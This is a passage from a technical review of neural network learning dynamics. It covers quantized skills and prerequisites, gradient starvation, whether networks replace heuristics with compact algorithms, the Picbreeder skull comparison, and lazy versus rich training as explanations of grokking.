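These results suggest, but don't establish, that prerequisites matter in ordinary pretraining. A composite task is usually harder than its parts, so it would tend to come later even if the model learned it separately, and the study has no equivalent of the four unrelated bits. Ties also count in favour of the hypothesis, and there may be many because the tests are so far apart. The consistency between models dropped substantially when the researchers defined emergence relative to each model's own best accuracy.

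Another of their results hints that a model has to learn to combine skills, separately from learning the skills themselves. They used tasks with similar internal representations to predict how accuracy on a composite task would develop. The predictions were much less accurate when they used only simple tasks and no other composites.

### Frequency can override reuse

Frequency and prerequisites can pull in opposite directions, and Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine them in one formula. The time to acquire a quantum $q$ is roughly

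$$T_q \propto \frac{\kappa_q(I)}{p_q}$$

Here $p_q$ is the share of examples that need $q$, and $I$ is the set of quanta the network already has. The conditional complexity $\kappa_q(I)$ measures how hard $q$ is to learn given $I$. It is the distance the weights still have to move, divided by how strongly each relevant example pushes them in the right direction. For example, a network that has learned to square a number should learn $x^8$ more easily, since squaring $x$ three times in a row gives $x^8$.

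To test this, Minniti and colleagues gave networks pairs of related tasks. The parent task was a parity of two bits. The child task combined the parent's answer with a second parity using the operation NAND, which returns 0 only when both inputs are 1. The network was trained only on the random bits, a label for the task and the final answer, so it could learn the child task without reusing the parent. The researchers varied how often the child task appeared relative to the parent.

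| Frequency of child relative to parent | Child learned first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 cases |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 cases |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 cases |

The functions were the same in all three conditions. The formula explains the reversal. If the child task comes up five times as often, the network should learn it first unless learning it directly is more than five times as hard as learning the parent. At that ratio, treating the tasks as separate skills also reproduced the loss curve better than assuming reuse. The researchers interpret this as the network taking a direct shortcut, although they inferred it from the loss and the order of learning, not from the network's weights. A network may therefore learn separate solutions even when a short shared procedure exists, because the end results come up in the training data more often than the intermediate steps.

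Another of their experiments shows a partial rule turning into a complete one. Each task was again a NAND of two parts. In the task they examined most closely, the network had learned one part by step 750, but took more than 10,000 further steps to learn the other, and the loss stayed near half a bit in between. Knowing one part is enough for half the inputs, because if that part is 0 the answer must be 1. So for most of training the network had a heuristic, and it reached the full rule by adding to the heuristic instead of replacing it. But this was a single run, and we can't tell from the loss whether the network computes the two parts separately.

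Outside parity tasks, the evidence for discrete units is less clear. Minniti and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer to write numbers in words, and broke down its training into components that each either applied to an example or didn't. These components accounted for about half of the variation in which examples the weight updates helped. The same number of components accounted for at least three-quarters when they could apply to varying degrees and could be negative. This suggests that much of what the transformer learned didn't fit neatly into on-or-off units. They have not tested the approach on natural language.

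### Are quanta heuristics?

Michaud and colleagues define a quantum broadly enough to include retrieving a fact or carrying out an algorithm. One general quantum is the induction head, a circuit found in many transformers. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Abernethy" once, the circuit can supply "Abernethy" the next time "Mrs" appears, even if the model never saw the name in training. Michaud and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues, who found that induction heads emerge in a discrete transition during training. So a skill that a network learns suddenly, as one of many, can still be a general procedure.

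An induction head is a compact algorithm for continuing a repeated sequence, but only a heuristic for predicting text in general, since it helps only when the text repeats itself and is sometimes wrong even then. The clusters that Michaud and colleagues found in a model trained on children's stories are also mixed. In one, the model predicted "time" after "Once upon a", which requires only knowing a stock phrase. In another, it seemed to choose the right noun from those already mentioned, which requires some use of context.

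The view that networks accumulate shallow heuristics depends on the quanta being independent, meaning that each reduces the loss by itself and doesn't affect how easily the network learns the others. In that case, training only adds more quanta. But if learning some quanta makes others easier to learn, the same step-by-step process can build a deep algorithm. The experiments with related parities show that this can happen, and the results from language models suggest that it may be common. These results are evidence against treating a trained network as a collection of unrelated rules, but they are compatible with a network that has many partly connected rules.

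The quantization model also has no way for a network to discard what it has learned. *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023) instead describes training as a series of jumps from one complete algorithm to another. In this framework, grokking is likely when a task has a few good algorithms among many bad ones, because the network takes a long time to find a good one. Gokhale chose the rates of these jumps to fit observed performance rather than deriving them from gradient descent. Neither model quite fits modular addition, where the network builds the trigonometric algorithm alongside its memorised answers and only later removes the answers. That result doesn't show whether a network would also remove heuristics that work on new inputs.

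Prerequisites also don't refute Vaintrob and Panickssery's main argument, because it concerns algorithms whose parts are useless on their own. In the parity experiments where networks seemed to build on earlier skills, the networks were rewarded directly for the simpler skills. When Liu, Liu and colleagues switched to the parity of four bits, with no reward for learning the parity of any two of them, the networks learned much more slowly.

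## What would make a network replace heuristics that already work?

A network whose heuristics already work well can improve by adding another partial rule, or by building a single algorithm that covers every case and then losing the old rules. The second route requires more of gradient descent, which has to find the algorithm, get enough signal from the loss to build it, and then lower the loss further by removing the heuristics.

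### Two small steps or one large one

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* supports the first route with a counting argument. Suppose one solution consists of two circuits, each of which needs 10 correct parameters and lowers the loss by itself. Another solution reaches the same loss with a single circuit that needs 20 correct parameters and doesn't lower the loss until all of them are right. The two solutions are equally complex if complexity means the number of parameters that have to be right, but guessing all 20 at once is exponentially harder than guessing two sets of 10 separately.

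If each parameter is a single bit, ten parameters have 2^10 = 1,024 possible settings, so a search that finds one circuit and then the other needs at most 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 tries. The indivisible circuit has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible settings, so finding it can take up to 512 times as many tries.

An indivisible algorithm can be harder to find than a set of heuristics even if it is much shorter. A 12-bit indivisible algorithm has 4,096 possible settings, while two 10-bit pieces found separately take at most 2,048 tries. A hundred 10-bit heuristics take 1,000 bits to write down but at most 102,400 tries to find, which is fewer than the 131,072 settings of a 17-bit indivisible algorithm. A search that takes easy steps can therefore end up with a solution many times longer than the shortest one.

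But gradient descent follows a slope rather than guessing bits, and a partly correct circuit may already lower the loss a little. Vaintrob and Panickssery also say that how easily a circuit is learned depends on the shape of the loss around it, as well as on the number of parameters. The counting argument is strongest for functions such as parity, where a partial rule doesn't reduce the loss, and weaker for modular addition, where each frequency of the trigonometric algorithm adds to the correct logit.

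### How a working rule weakens the signal for the next one

An algorithm that gradient descent could find may still get very little signal if other rules already give the right answers. If $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer and $z$ is that answer's logit, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to $z$ is

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p)$$

so the push to raise that logit is proportional to $1-p$. At $p = 0.5$ the push is 0.5, and at $p = 0.99$ it is 0.01, one fiftieth as much. The source of the network's confidence makes no difference.

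Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They analysed a small network under strong simplifying assumptions. Every example of one class contains a first feature, and a fraction $\lambda$ of them also contain a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. The network learns the first feature sooner and uses it to classify the examples that contain both, so the training signal from those examples fades before the network has learned the second feature well.

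The network's logit for the second feature alone is provably at most $\lambda$ times its logit for the first feature alone. Suppose 10% of the examples contain the second feature, and training stops when the network is 99.99% confident on examples that contain only the first. The network is then at most 72% confident on an input that contains only the second. To be 99% confident on that input, it would need a logit of about 46 for the first feature, which means an error probability of around $10^{-20}$. In this analysis, the logit grows more slowly than the logarithm of training time, so no practical run would reach that logit.

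They also trained an image classifier on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening all the dogs and darkening all the cats. It reached 100% accuracy on new photographs altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, slightly worse than guessing. This result doesn't isolate starvation, because brightness is also a much simpler feature than a cat's shape, so a simplicity bias would have produced it too.

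*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines starvation more generally, as occurring when strengthening one feature lowers the fully trained network's response to another. The paper proves that this happens between two coupled features of unequal strength, for networks whose internal features stay nearly fixed during training. The loss used in the proof includes weight decay, so weight decay does not prevent starvation in this setting. A small experiment was consistent with this result. A two-layer network trained to separate two interlocking groups of points learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. When the groups were shifted slightly so that a nearly straight boundary could just separate them, the network learned that boundary instead. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not bring back the curve.

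Gradient starvation slows the learning of further heuristics as well as of a general algorithm. Suppose a network is classifying examples into ten classes, and its heuristics give the correct class $p = 0.99$ on 99% of examples but leave it guessing, at $p = 0.1$, on the other 1%. The average training signal, measured as $1 - p$, is $0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.9 \approx 0.019$, compared with 0.9 before training. Nearly half of it comes from the 1% of examples that the heuristics miss. A further heuristic that worked only on the easy examples would get a signal of about 0.01, a patch for the hard examples would get about 0.009, and a complete algorithm would get the full 0.019. The algorithm would get about twice the signal of the patch, but that is a small advantage if the algorithm is hundreds of times harder to find.

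This also shows why starvation is sometimes less severe than the term suggests. When a heuristic fails often enough, the counterexamples still provide a training signal. Chou and Hoang base their idea of shortcut saturation on this.

A more direct remedy is to stop the network from becoming so confident. *Gradient Starvation* replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits, called spectral decoupling, which keeps $p$ away from 1. In one experiment, a network classified coloured digits whose colour usually matched the label in training but usually contradicted it in the test. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty, and label noise limited the best possible score to 75%. The researchers tuned the penalty using the test conditions, so 68.4% is a best-case result.

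Restoring the signal led the network trained with the penalty to learn a second rule, based on the digit's shape, but did not remove the colour rule. On coloured images with the digits removed, both networks scored 9.4% because both still answered by colour. The penalised network was less confident in those answers, so the shape of the digit could outweigh the colour when the digit was visible.

### When a second rule still pays

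Redundant rules can still lower the loss if they fail on different inputs. Vaintrob and Panickssery give an example in which each rule is certain on 90% of images. Pure guessing gives a loss of 2.30, one rule lowers it to 0.23, and a second, independent rule lowers it to 0.023.

A third such rule would reduce the loss to 0.0023. The first rule lowers it by 2.07, the second by 0.207 and the third by 0.0207, each a tenth of the one before. With weight decay, a rule is worth keeping only if it lowers cross-entropy by more than it adds to the penalty. If each rule added 0.05 to the penalty, the total of cross-entropy and penalty would be lowest with two rules. If the rules all failed on the same images, the total would be lowest with one.

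Vaintrob and Panickssery tested whether networks learn redundant circuits in practice. They generated images that combined a handwritten digit with an artificial pattern, and made the two about equally complex. The digit and the pattern always had the same label, so a network could have used either one alone, but it learned both at comparable rates.

They then moved the weights in directions that destroyed one circuit and preserved the other. The preserved circuit's loss hardly changed, but the whole network's loss rose noticeably. They had expected the network's loss to stay flat, as it would if one circuit were only a backup. They describe the loss around the solution as a set of sloped canyons. In each canyon one circuit works, and the floor slopes down towards a point where both work. SGD can therefore enter a canyon by learning one circuit, then continue downhill until it has learned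 both.

In Shah and colleagues' experiment, networks shown a digit joined to a photograph relied entirely on the digit. This result probably differs from Vaintrob and Panickssery's because photographs of cars and trucks are much harder to learn than zeros and ones, whereas Vaintrob and Panickssery deliberately matched the difficulty of their two tasks. *Gradient Starvation* likewise predicts harm mainly when features differ greatly in strength. A network may therefore learn several heuristics of similar difficulty and still fail to learn a much harder algorithm.

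Modular addition complicates the view of training as a search that finds one circuit at a time. In Vaintrob and Panickssery's version of the network, the circuits for different frequencies formed in sequence, but two or three often appeared at or nearly the same time. If the network found each circuit independently and by chance, circuits would form at random intervals and such clusters would be rare. Starvation makes the clusters more puzzling, since the first circuit to form should weaken the signal for the next. Vaintrob and Panickssery did not analyse the timing statistically, but they expect the detailed shape of the loss near the solution to explain the clusters.

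### What unifying would save

Once the cross-entropy is nearly flat, weight decay is the most obvious pressure left that could favour replacement. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose $n$ heuristics, each with squared norm $c$, together fit the data, and a single algorithm with squared norm $C$ would give the same outputs. The penalties are $\frac{\alpha}{2}nc$ and $\frac{\alpha}{2}C$, so weight decay favours the algorithm when

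$$C < nc$$

If each heuristic adds $c = 1$ to the squared norm and the algorithm adds $C = 40$, the algorithm has the lower penalty once it can replace more than 40 heuristics. Replacing 100 heuristics would cut the squared norm from 100 to 40. The reduction grows with the variety of cases in the data, because the number of heuristics, $n$, rises and $C$ does not.

However, training has to build the algorithm before it can remove the heuristics. If it built the whole algorithm while the heuristics stayed in place, the squared norm would reach 140. A half-built algorithm may add to the penalty without improving any answer, and weight decay then shrinks it along with the other weights. Even a finished algorithm can't reduce the cross-entropy by more than the loss that remains with the heuristics.

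The outlook is better once the network contains a small but complete copy of the algorithm. Suppose the copy supplies a share $s$ of the logits and the heuristics supply the rest. By the same scaling rule as in Theorem D.4, the squared norm in a network with $\kappa$ layers is

$$nc\,(1-s)^{2/\kappa} + C\,s^{2/\kappa}$$

With two layers, this falls in a straight line from 100 to 40, so weight decay favours the algorithm from the start. With four layers, it first rises to about 108, when the algorithm supplies 14% of the logits, and drops below 100 only when the algorithm supplies about 48%. Weight decay would then favour the algorithm only once its share of the logits was large enough, and would work against it before that. Real networks may not face this barrier, since the mixtures that Varma and colleagues observed looked more like the case where $\kappa$ is below 2.

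The calculation suggests that replacement is most likely when one algorithm can replace many heuristics, and when parts of that algorithm are useful before it is complete or are already present in the heuristics. The grokked networks met both conditions. Memorising their training data meant storing thousands of answers, and each frequency contributed to the logits separately, so the algorithm could help before it was complete. A language model with a few dozen good rules for a task may meet neither condition.

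Vaintrob and Panickssery expect that a network may also overwrite old circuits when the circuits it has learned begin to use up its parameters. They found that large circuits mostly survived to the end of training in small models and in models whose training stopped early.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Researchers can rarely compare a network trained by gradient descent with a more compact network that computes exactly the same function. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found such pairs in the archive of Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. A small neural network drew each picture by converting each pixel's position into a colour. Between generations, an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT changed both the networks' wiring and their weights.

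One of these networks draws a nearly symmetrical skull. The researchers converted it into an equivalent network with ordinary layers, then trained the same architecture from random weights with SGD to reproduce the picture. The new network's picture looked identical. Because the only inputs are pixel positions, the researchers could draw the activity of every neuron as a picture and compare the two networks in full.

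In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the SGD network, the two sides did not match until the output layer, and the neurons showed a patchwork of irregular patterns. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas in the SGD network it only distorted the picture.

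Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because several disconnected mechanisms handle the same regularity, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity has one mechanism and different features stay separate. Kumar and colleagues thought the disorder was unlikely to come from looking at one neuron at a time, and the contrast between the two kinds of organisation remained when they moved the weights in random directions instead.

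This is good evidence that SGD can miss a more unified solution, because that solution exists in the architecture the researchers trained. But little in the experiment favoured it, since every pixel was in the training data and there were no unseen inputs on which a unified network could do better. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem as networks that agree on the observed data but differ under intervention. One symmetric mechanism would replace only two separate halves, so $n$ is 2 in the earlier comparison and the norm that weight decay penalises would fall by at most half.

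Kumar and colleagues emphasize the order of learning most. Among the evolved skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared long before anything that looked like a face, and later pictures inherited it. The network trained with SGD learned the skull directly, and learned its two sides separately. They argue that merging the sides afterwards would be much harder than starting from symmetry, and might need a lot of data or computation. They suspect that language models have a similar problem, since a model that learns calculus before its arithmetic is reliable may develop separate arithmetic heuristics for calculus.

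Kumar and colleagues have much thinner evidence from language models. GPT-3 counted a mixture of pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this error. They acknowledge that GPT-4 may have learned one procedure for counting, or may have heuristics that cover more cases.

They also limit the claim to what they call conventional SGD, which means training a fixed architecture towards a single target. The evolutionary algorithm may matter less than the lack of a target. In earlier work they cite, NEAT produced much more bloated networks than the originals when it had to reproduce a given Picbreeder image without human guidance. They leave open whether training on many skulls would lead a network to a shared mechanism for symmetry. The cost comparison gives some reason to expect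 that it would, because one mechanism would then replace many.

Later experiments suggest that architecture matters too. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network and retrained it from new random weights. The retrained network developed partly unified features, many of them symmetric, but never recovered the original solution. Starting from a densely connected network, they obtained clearer features by repeatedly removing one of any two neurons with nearly the same activity and retraining. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero on the paper's measure of unified structure, so having few weights was not enough. For each picture, the score also peaked at a particular depth and fell in both shallower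 and deeper networks.

The researchers' measure is the share of weights they can change slightly without stopping an image-reading model from recognising the picture. It is crude because a weight that does almost nothing counts in the network's favour. It is better suited to comparing networks of the same size than to showing that a network reuses its parts.

A unified solution can also break down under further training. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) trained networks alternately on two versions of a picture, such as a skull with its mouth closed and open, using only part of the image. The rest of the picture degraded less in evolved networks than in SGD networks, as long as the change suited the evolved networks' structure. When the change was an arbitrary X painted on one side, all the networks degraded badly.

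Lehman and Stanley then added spare neurons to the evolved networks, with connections so weak that the picture did not change. The more spare neurons they added, the more damage the same training did. They had predicted this because they expected gradient descent to turn the spare capacity into new features regardless of the existing structure. The result fits the idea that a shortage of weights protects compact solutions. But too little capacity can also prevent a network from learning such a solution. Networks as small as the hand-built version failed to learn the function $|x|$ from scratch, although two ReLU units can compute it exactly.

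Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to get gradient descent to prefer unified solutions in *Are UFOs Real?*. They added a second network that compresses the first network's activity through a narrow bottleneck and then reconstructs it, and penalised the first network when the reconstruction was poor. The penalty remains when the task loss is close to zero, so it provides a training signal that cross-entropy no longer does. In networks trained to draw a butterfly, the neurons' patterns became visibly more regular.

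On division modulo 97, a transformer with both this penalty and weight decay typically grokked in about a twelfth of the training steps it needed with weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the penalty cut the number of steps by a factor of more than 100. Sheppard and colleagues conclude that open-ended search like Picbreeder's may not be necessary for unified representations. The step counts exclude the training of the second network, and in the modular experiment, as in other grokking experiments, the network moved from memorisation to an algorithm. In the butterfly experiment, the penalty reached full strength within the first tenth of training, so it acted largely while the features were forming. Neither experiment tested whether the penalty would make a network give up heuristics that already work on unseen inputs.

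## Does finding an algorithm require the network to learn new features?

In lazy training, a network fits its training data while its internal layers stay close to their random starting state. Training only adjusts how much the output relies on each feature those layers happen to compute. In rich training, the features themselves change substantially. The trigonometric network for modular addition must have changed its features, since random weights don't represent numbers as angles at five particular frequencies. If compact algorithms generally depend on such changes, anything that keeps training lazy also prevents the network from finding them.

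### Fixed features

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, define lazy training by comparing a network with its linearisation, the straight-line approximation around the starting weights $w_0$:

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ measures how sensitive the output on input $x$ is to a small change in each weight. In the linearised network these sensitivities are fixed features of the input, and training only changes their multipliers, $w-w_0$. The linearised network always approximates the real one well for the first few steps, and training is called lazy if it still does at the end.

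Such a network can compute complicated functions of $x$, but it is a linear model in its weights. What it learns depends on the neural tangent kernel:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot\nabla_w f(w_0,x')$$

A small gradient step on example $x'$ changes the output on $x$ in proportion to the kernel $K(x,x')$, which therefore measures how much learning about one input carries over to another. In lazy training, the random starting weights determine the kernel, and it stays fixed throughout training. In rich training, the kernel changes, and inputs that play the same role in the task can develop similar features.

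### What makes training lazy

Whether training is lazy depends more on scale than on the number of weights. Chizat and colleagues show that multiplying a network's output by a large factor makes training lazy, provided the output starts near zero. A tiny change in the weights then changes the output a great deal, so the network fits the data before the output's sensitivity to each weight has changed much. Larger starting weights have the same effect in plain multi-layer networks. The effect of width depends on how the output is normalised. In a two-layer network with $m$ units, dividing the output by $\sqrt{m}$ leads to lazy training as $m$ grows, while dividing by $m$ does not.

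Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, work out the transition exactly for a very simple model. Its output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each input has the coefficient $\beta = w_+^2 - w_-^2$. Both weights start at $\alpha$, so every coefficient starts at zero. Suppose training has to raise one coefficient to 1. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps the product $w_+w_-$ constant, which determines where the two weights end up:

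| Starting weight $\alpha$ | Final $w_+$ | Final $w_-$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.025 | 9.975 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.010 |

The output's sensitivity to each weight is proportional to that weight. The sensitivities change by 0.25% when the weights start large, but when the weights start small, one sensitivity grows tenfold and the other shrinks to a tenth of its initial value.

The two starts lead to different solutions when there are fewer examples than inputs. Woodworth and colleagues prove that, among the coefficients that fit the data exactly, a very large $\alpha$ leads to those with the smallest L2 norm and a very small $\alpha$ to those with the smallest L1 norm. The L1 solution tends to have many zeros. If only $r$ of $d$ inputs matter, it needs on the order of $r\log d$ examples to generalise, while the L2 solution needs on the order of $d$. For 5 relevant inputs out of 10,000, leaving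 out constant factors, that is about 46 examples for the L1 solution and 10,000 for the L2 solution. The rich limit is hard to reach, though, because $\alpha$ has to be exponentially small, whereas a moderately large $\alpha$ is enough for the lazy limit. Many networks may therefore train between these limits.

On photographs, the difference between the regimes is large but harder to interpret. Chizat and colleagues trained a widened VGG-11, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. It reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when linearised. The linearised network classified only 61.0% of its training images correctly, so part of the gap arose because it didn't fit the data. Other methods with fixed features reached 82% to 84% test accuracy.

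### Three relevant bits out of forty

Sparse parity is a cleaner test. It is the single-task version of the multitask problem that Michaud and colleagues used, and its label is the parity of $k$ particular bits in a string of $n$ random bits. With $n = 40$ and $k = 3$, there are 9,880 possible triples. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong triples, so 20 examples are usually enough to identify the right one.

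A lazy network can't use this. The function it learns is a weighted sum of $K(x,x_i)$ over the training examples $x_i$, so $P$ examples give it a space of at most $P$ dimensions, and the labels don't affect which dimensions those are. The 9,880 parities are all uncorrelated with one another, so representing them all takes 9,880 dimensions. Averaged over the possible triples, the best function in the space accounts for at most $P/9{,}880$ of the variation in the label. With 1,000 examples, that is about 10%. The same limit applies if $P$ is the number of weights, because a lazy network has only one fixed feature per weight. The number of possible sets grows roughly as $n^k$, and so does the number of examples and features that a fixed kernel needs.

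Networks that change their features can learn parities with far fewer weights than networks in the lazy regime need. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four bits out of up to 30. For nearly every kind, at least a fifth of the runs succeeded within 100,000 steps, given a suitable step size. One kind had only ten hidden units, or a few hundred weights with 30 inputs. There are 27,405 ways to choose four bits from 30, so the same network in the lazy regime would have far too few features to learn most of those parities.

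Even with feature learning, however, the search takes a lot of computation. Methods that learn from noisy averages over examples, as gradient descent does, need on the order of $n^k$ measurements to find the right bits, and the number of training steps in these experiments also grew as a power of $n$ that increased with $k$. Barak and colleagues drew new examples at every step, so this experiment shows that feature learning reduces the number of features needed, but doesn't show that it reduces the amount of data needed.

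### Progress before the loss falls

The networks' error on parity stayed close to chance for most of training, then dropped quickly. This looks like a random search that eventually succeeds by chance, which is roughly how Vaintrob and Panickssery treat training in their counting argument.

But Barak and colleagues found that the search was not random. A random search is most likely to succeed on its first tries, yet in a million runs none finished unusually early. Networks with the same starting weights also took similar amounts of time when trained on different examples.

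The explanation is in the gradient. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the label $y$ is the product of the $k$ relevant bits. The gradient for a hidden unit's weight on bit $i$ depends on the average of $y\,x_i$ over the inputs that switch the unit on. If bit $i$ is relevant, multiplying $y$ by $x_i$ removes that bit and leaves a product of $k-1$ bits. If it is irrelevant, the result is a product of $k+1$ bits. Whether a unit is on tends to correlate more strongly with products of fewer bits, so the weights on relevant bits get a slightly stronger push. These small differences add up long before the loss changes. Gradient descent therefore doesn't learn parity in the way the counting argument assumes, although the argument is roughly right about how hard parity is to learn.

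Sparse parity can also produce grokking, which Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla studied in *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023). Gning and Dohmatob, who based their solvable model on this task, summarise the finding as a competition between a dense subnetwork that memorises and a sparse one that generalises. According to Truong, Truong and colleagues in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), the weights of specific neurons grew before the network generalised. This resembles Varma and colleagues' two competing circuits, except that the change is accompanied by growth in a few neurons as well as a fall in the total norm.

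### Grokking from a lazy start

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that the memorising phase of grokking is lazy training, in which the network fits the training data with its random initial features, and that it generalises only after those features have changed.

Their evidence includes a two-layer network that learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the possible input pairs, with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It grokked while its parameter norm rose, so a falling norm cannot be the general cause of grokking.

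The main example in the paper is a network that has to learn a quadratic function of $D$ inputs:

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}(\beta\cdot x)^2$$

The label depends on the input only through one direction, $\beta$. Each hidden unit applies the function $h + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}h^2$, so when $\epsilon$ is small the starting features are mostly linear and suit the task badly. The starting kernel needs about $D^2/(2\epsilon)$ examples, while a network that turns its weights towards $\beta$ needs on the order of $D$. For $D = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, feature learning therefore cuts the number of examples needed from about 10,000 to roughly 100. With a training set of intermediate size, the network first fits a linear function, which raises its test loss. Later, the weights line up with $\beta$ and the test loss falls.

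Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues then varied the scale of the output. A larger scale made training lazier and lengthened the delay, while a small enough scale removed it. With the usual optimiser and loss, the same adjustment also removed grokking from the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the proposed cause directly.

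Generalisation also depends on how well the starting features suit the task. In another experiment, the researchers used as labels the patterns that were 1st, 70th and 100th easiest for the starting kernel to learn. The network generalised immediately on the first, grokked on the second and never generalised on the third. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (2025) goes further and describes grokking as a special case of bad initialisation.

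The lazy-to-rich account is mostly about timing. It doesn't explain ungrokking, which depends on which solution rich training leads to.

### Sliding along the zero-loss solutions

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, prove that both phases occur in a broad class of networks with large starting weights and slight weight decay. Let $\alpha$ be the scale of the starting weights and $\lambda$ the decay strength. At first, weight decay shrinks all the weights in proportion, so their scale at time $t$ is $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$, while their direction hardly changes. The network stays lazy as long as this scale is large. It reaches 1 at

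$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\alpha$$

and soon afterwards the network moves towards the solution with the smallest norm, if it is predicting numbers, or the largest margin, if it is classifying. With $\alpha = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, the lazy phase lasts about 4,600 units of training time. Doubling the starting weights adds only about 700 units, but halving the decay doubles the wait. The norm-separation law has a similar form. Lyu and colleagues' proof doesn't guarantee that the network reaches the best such solution, only that it approaches a point that meets the necessary conditions.

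One of their examples closely matches the contrast between a lookup table and a rule. A model was given 5% of the entries in a 97 × 97 multiplication table and had to fill in the rest. In the lazy phase, such a model provably reproduces the entries it has seen and puts zero almost everywhere else. The complete table has a much simpler description, because each entry is its row number times its column number. A preference for small norms leads the model to this simpler solution. The training loss reached its minimum after about ten steps, but the test loss fell sharply only after about a million.

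Boursier and colleagues describe the second phase geometrically in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025). In a network with more weights than it needs, the weight settings with zero training loss form a high-dimensional surface. Training first moves the network quickly to the lazy solution on this surface. Weight decay then slowly moves the weights along the surface towards smaller norms, because if it pulls them off the surface, the training loss rises and its gradient pushes them back.

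The simplest case has two weights, $u$ and $v$, whose product must equal 1. A network at $u = 10$, $v = 0.1$ already fits perfectly, with a squared norm of about 100. Weight decay moves it along the curve $uv = 1$ to $u = v = 1$, where the squared norm is 2. In a larger network, different weights that give the same answers on the training data can give different answers elsewhere, so moving between them can change test accuracy.

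This theory complements Varma and colleagues' argument about which of the solutions that fit the training data has the smallest norm, because it describes how a network reaches that solution. Together they can explain ungrokking.

### Do features change before the jump?

A strict division into a lazy phase and a rich phase is probably too simple. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) split each network into its final linear layer, the readout, and the representation the earlier layers produce. They projected the representation onto random sets of dimensions and found the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear boundary could still separate the classes at least half the time. A smaller number means the representation separates the classes more robustly.

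Chou and colleagues measured this on modular addition, permutation composition and sparse parity with 3 relevant bits out of 40. About 20% to 80% of the total improvement on training inputs, and about 5% to 50% on test inputs, came before test accuracy began to rise. Over the same period, the updates to the readout suited the training examples much better than the test examples. They conclude that the representation was improving all along, but more slowly than the readout was fitting the training data.

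This rules out the idea that features stay fixed until the jump. It counts less against Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues' broader account. They treat laziness as a matter of degree, and an early improvement of only 5% is close to what they would expect. Gning and Dohmatob also suggest that the lazy-to-rich transition may just be a difference between fast and slow learning.

Chou and colleagues are more critical of grokking on handwritten digits, which Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had induced by enlarging the starting weights and training on only 1,000 images. In that experiment, the representation got worse before test accuracy rose. With ordinary starting weights and the full training set, the deterioration and the delay in test accuracy disappeared. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues had used the same set-up to support their account, so we can learn little about how networks find algorithms from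 that part of their evidence.

### Rich training can settle on the wrong features

Learning new features seems necessary for finding a compact algorithm when the starting features suit the task poorly and data is limited. Feature learning doesn't require gradient descent, or even a neural network. Truong and colleagues cite work by Mallinar and colleagues in which a kernel method that uses neither learned features and grokked modular arithmetic.

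Changing the features is not enough to make a network generalise, though. In the same preprint, Truong and colleagues measured how evenly a network's internal activity spreads over the available directions. In one-layer transformers trained on modular arithmetic, the activity became concentrated in all ten runs, on average about 1,000 steps before the network generalised. In feed-forward networks, the activity also became concentrated, but the networks did not generalise. They suspect that architecture plays a role, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Lyu and colleagues' two-layer feed-forward network did grok modular addition.

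Lyu and colleagues also constructed a case in which the rich phase ruins a good solution. Training their simple linear model initially favours solutions that use many inputs a little, and later favours solutions that rely on few inputs. They generated labels that suited the first kind of solution and trained the model on 32 examples. Test accuracy reached 100% early on but fell to nearly 50% after much longer training, an effect they call misgrokking.

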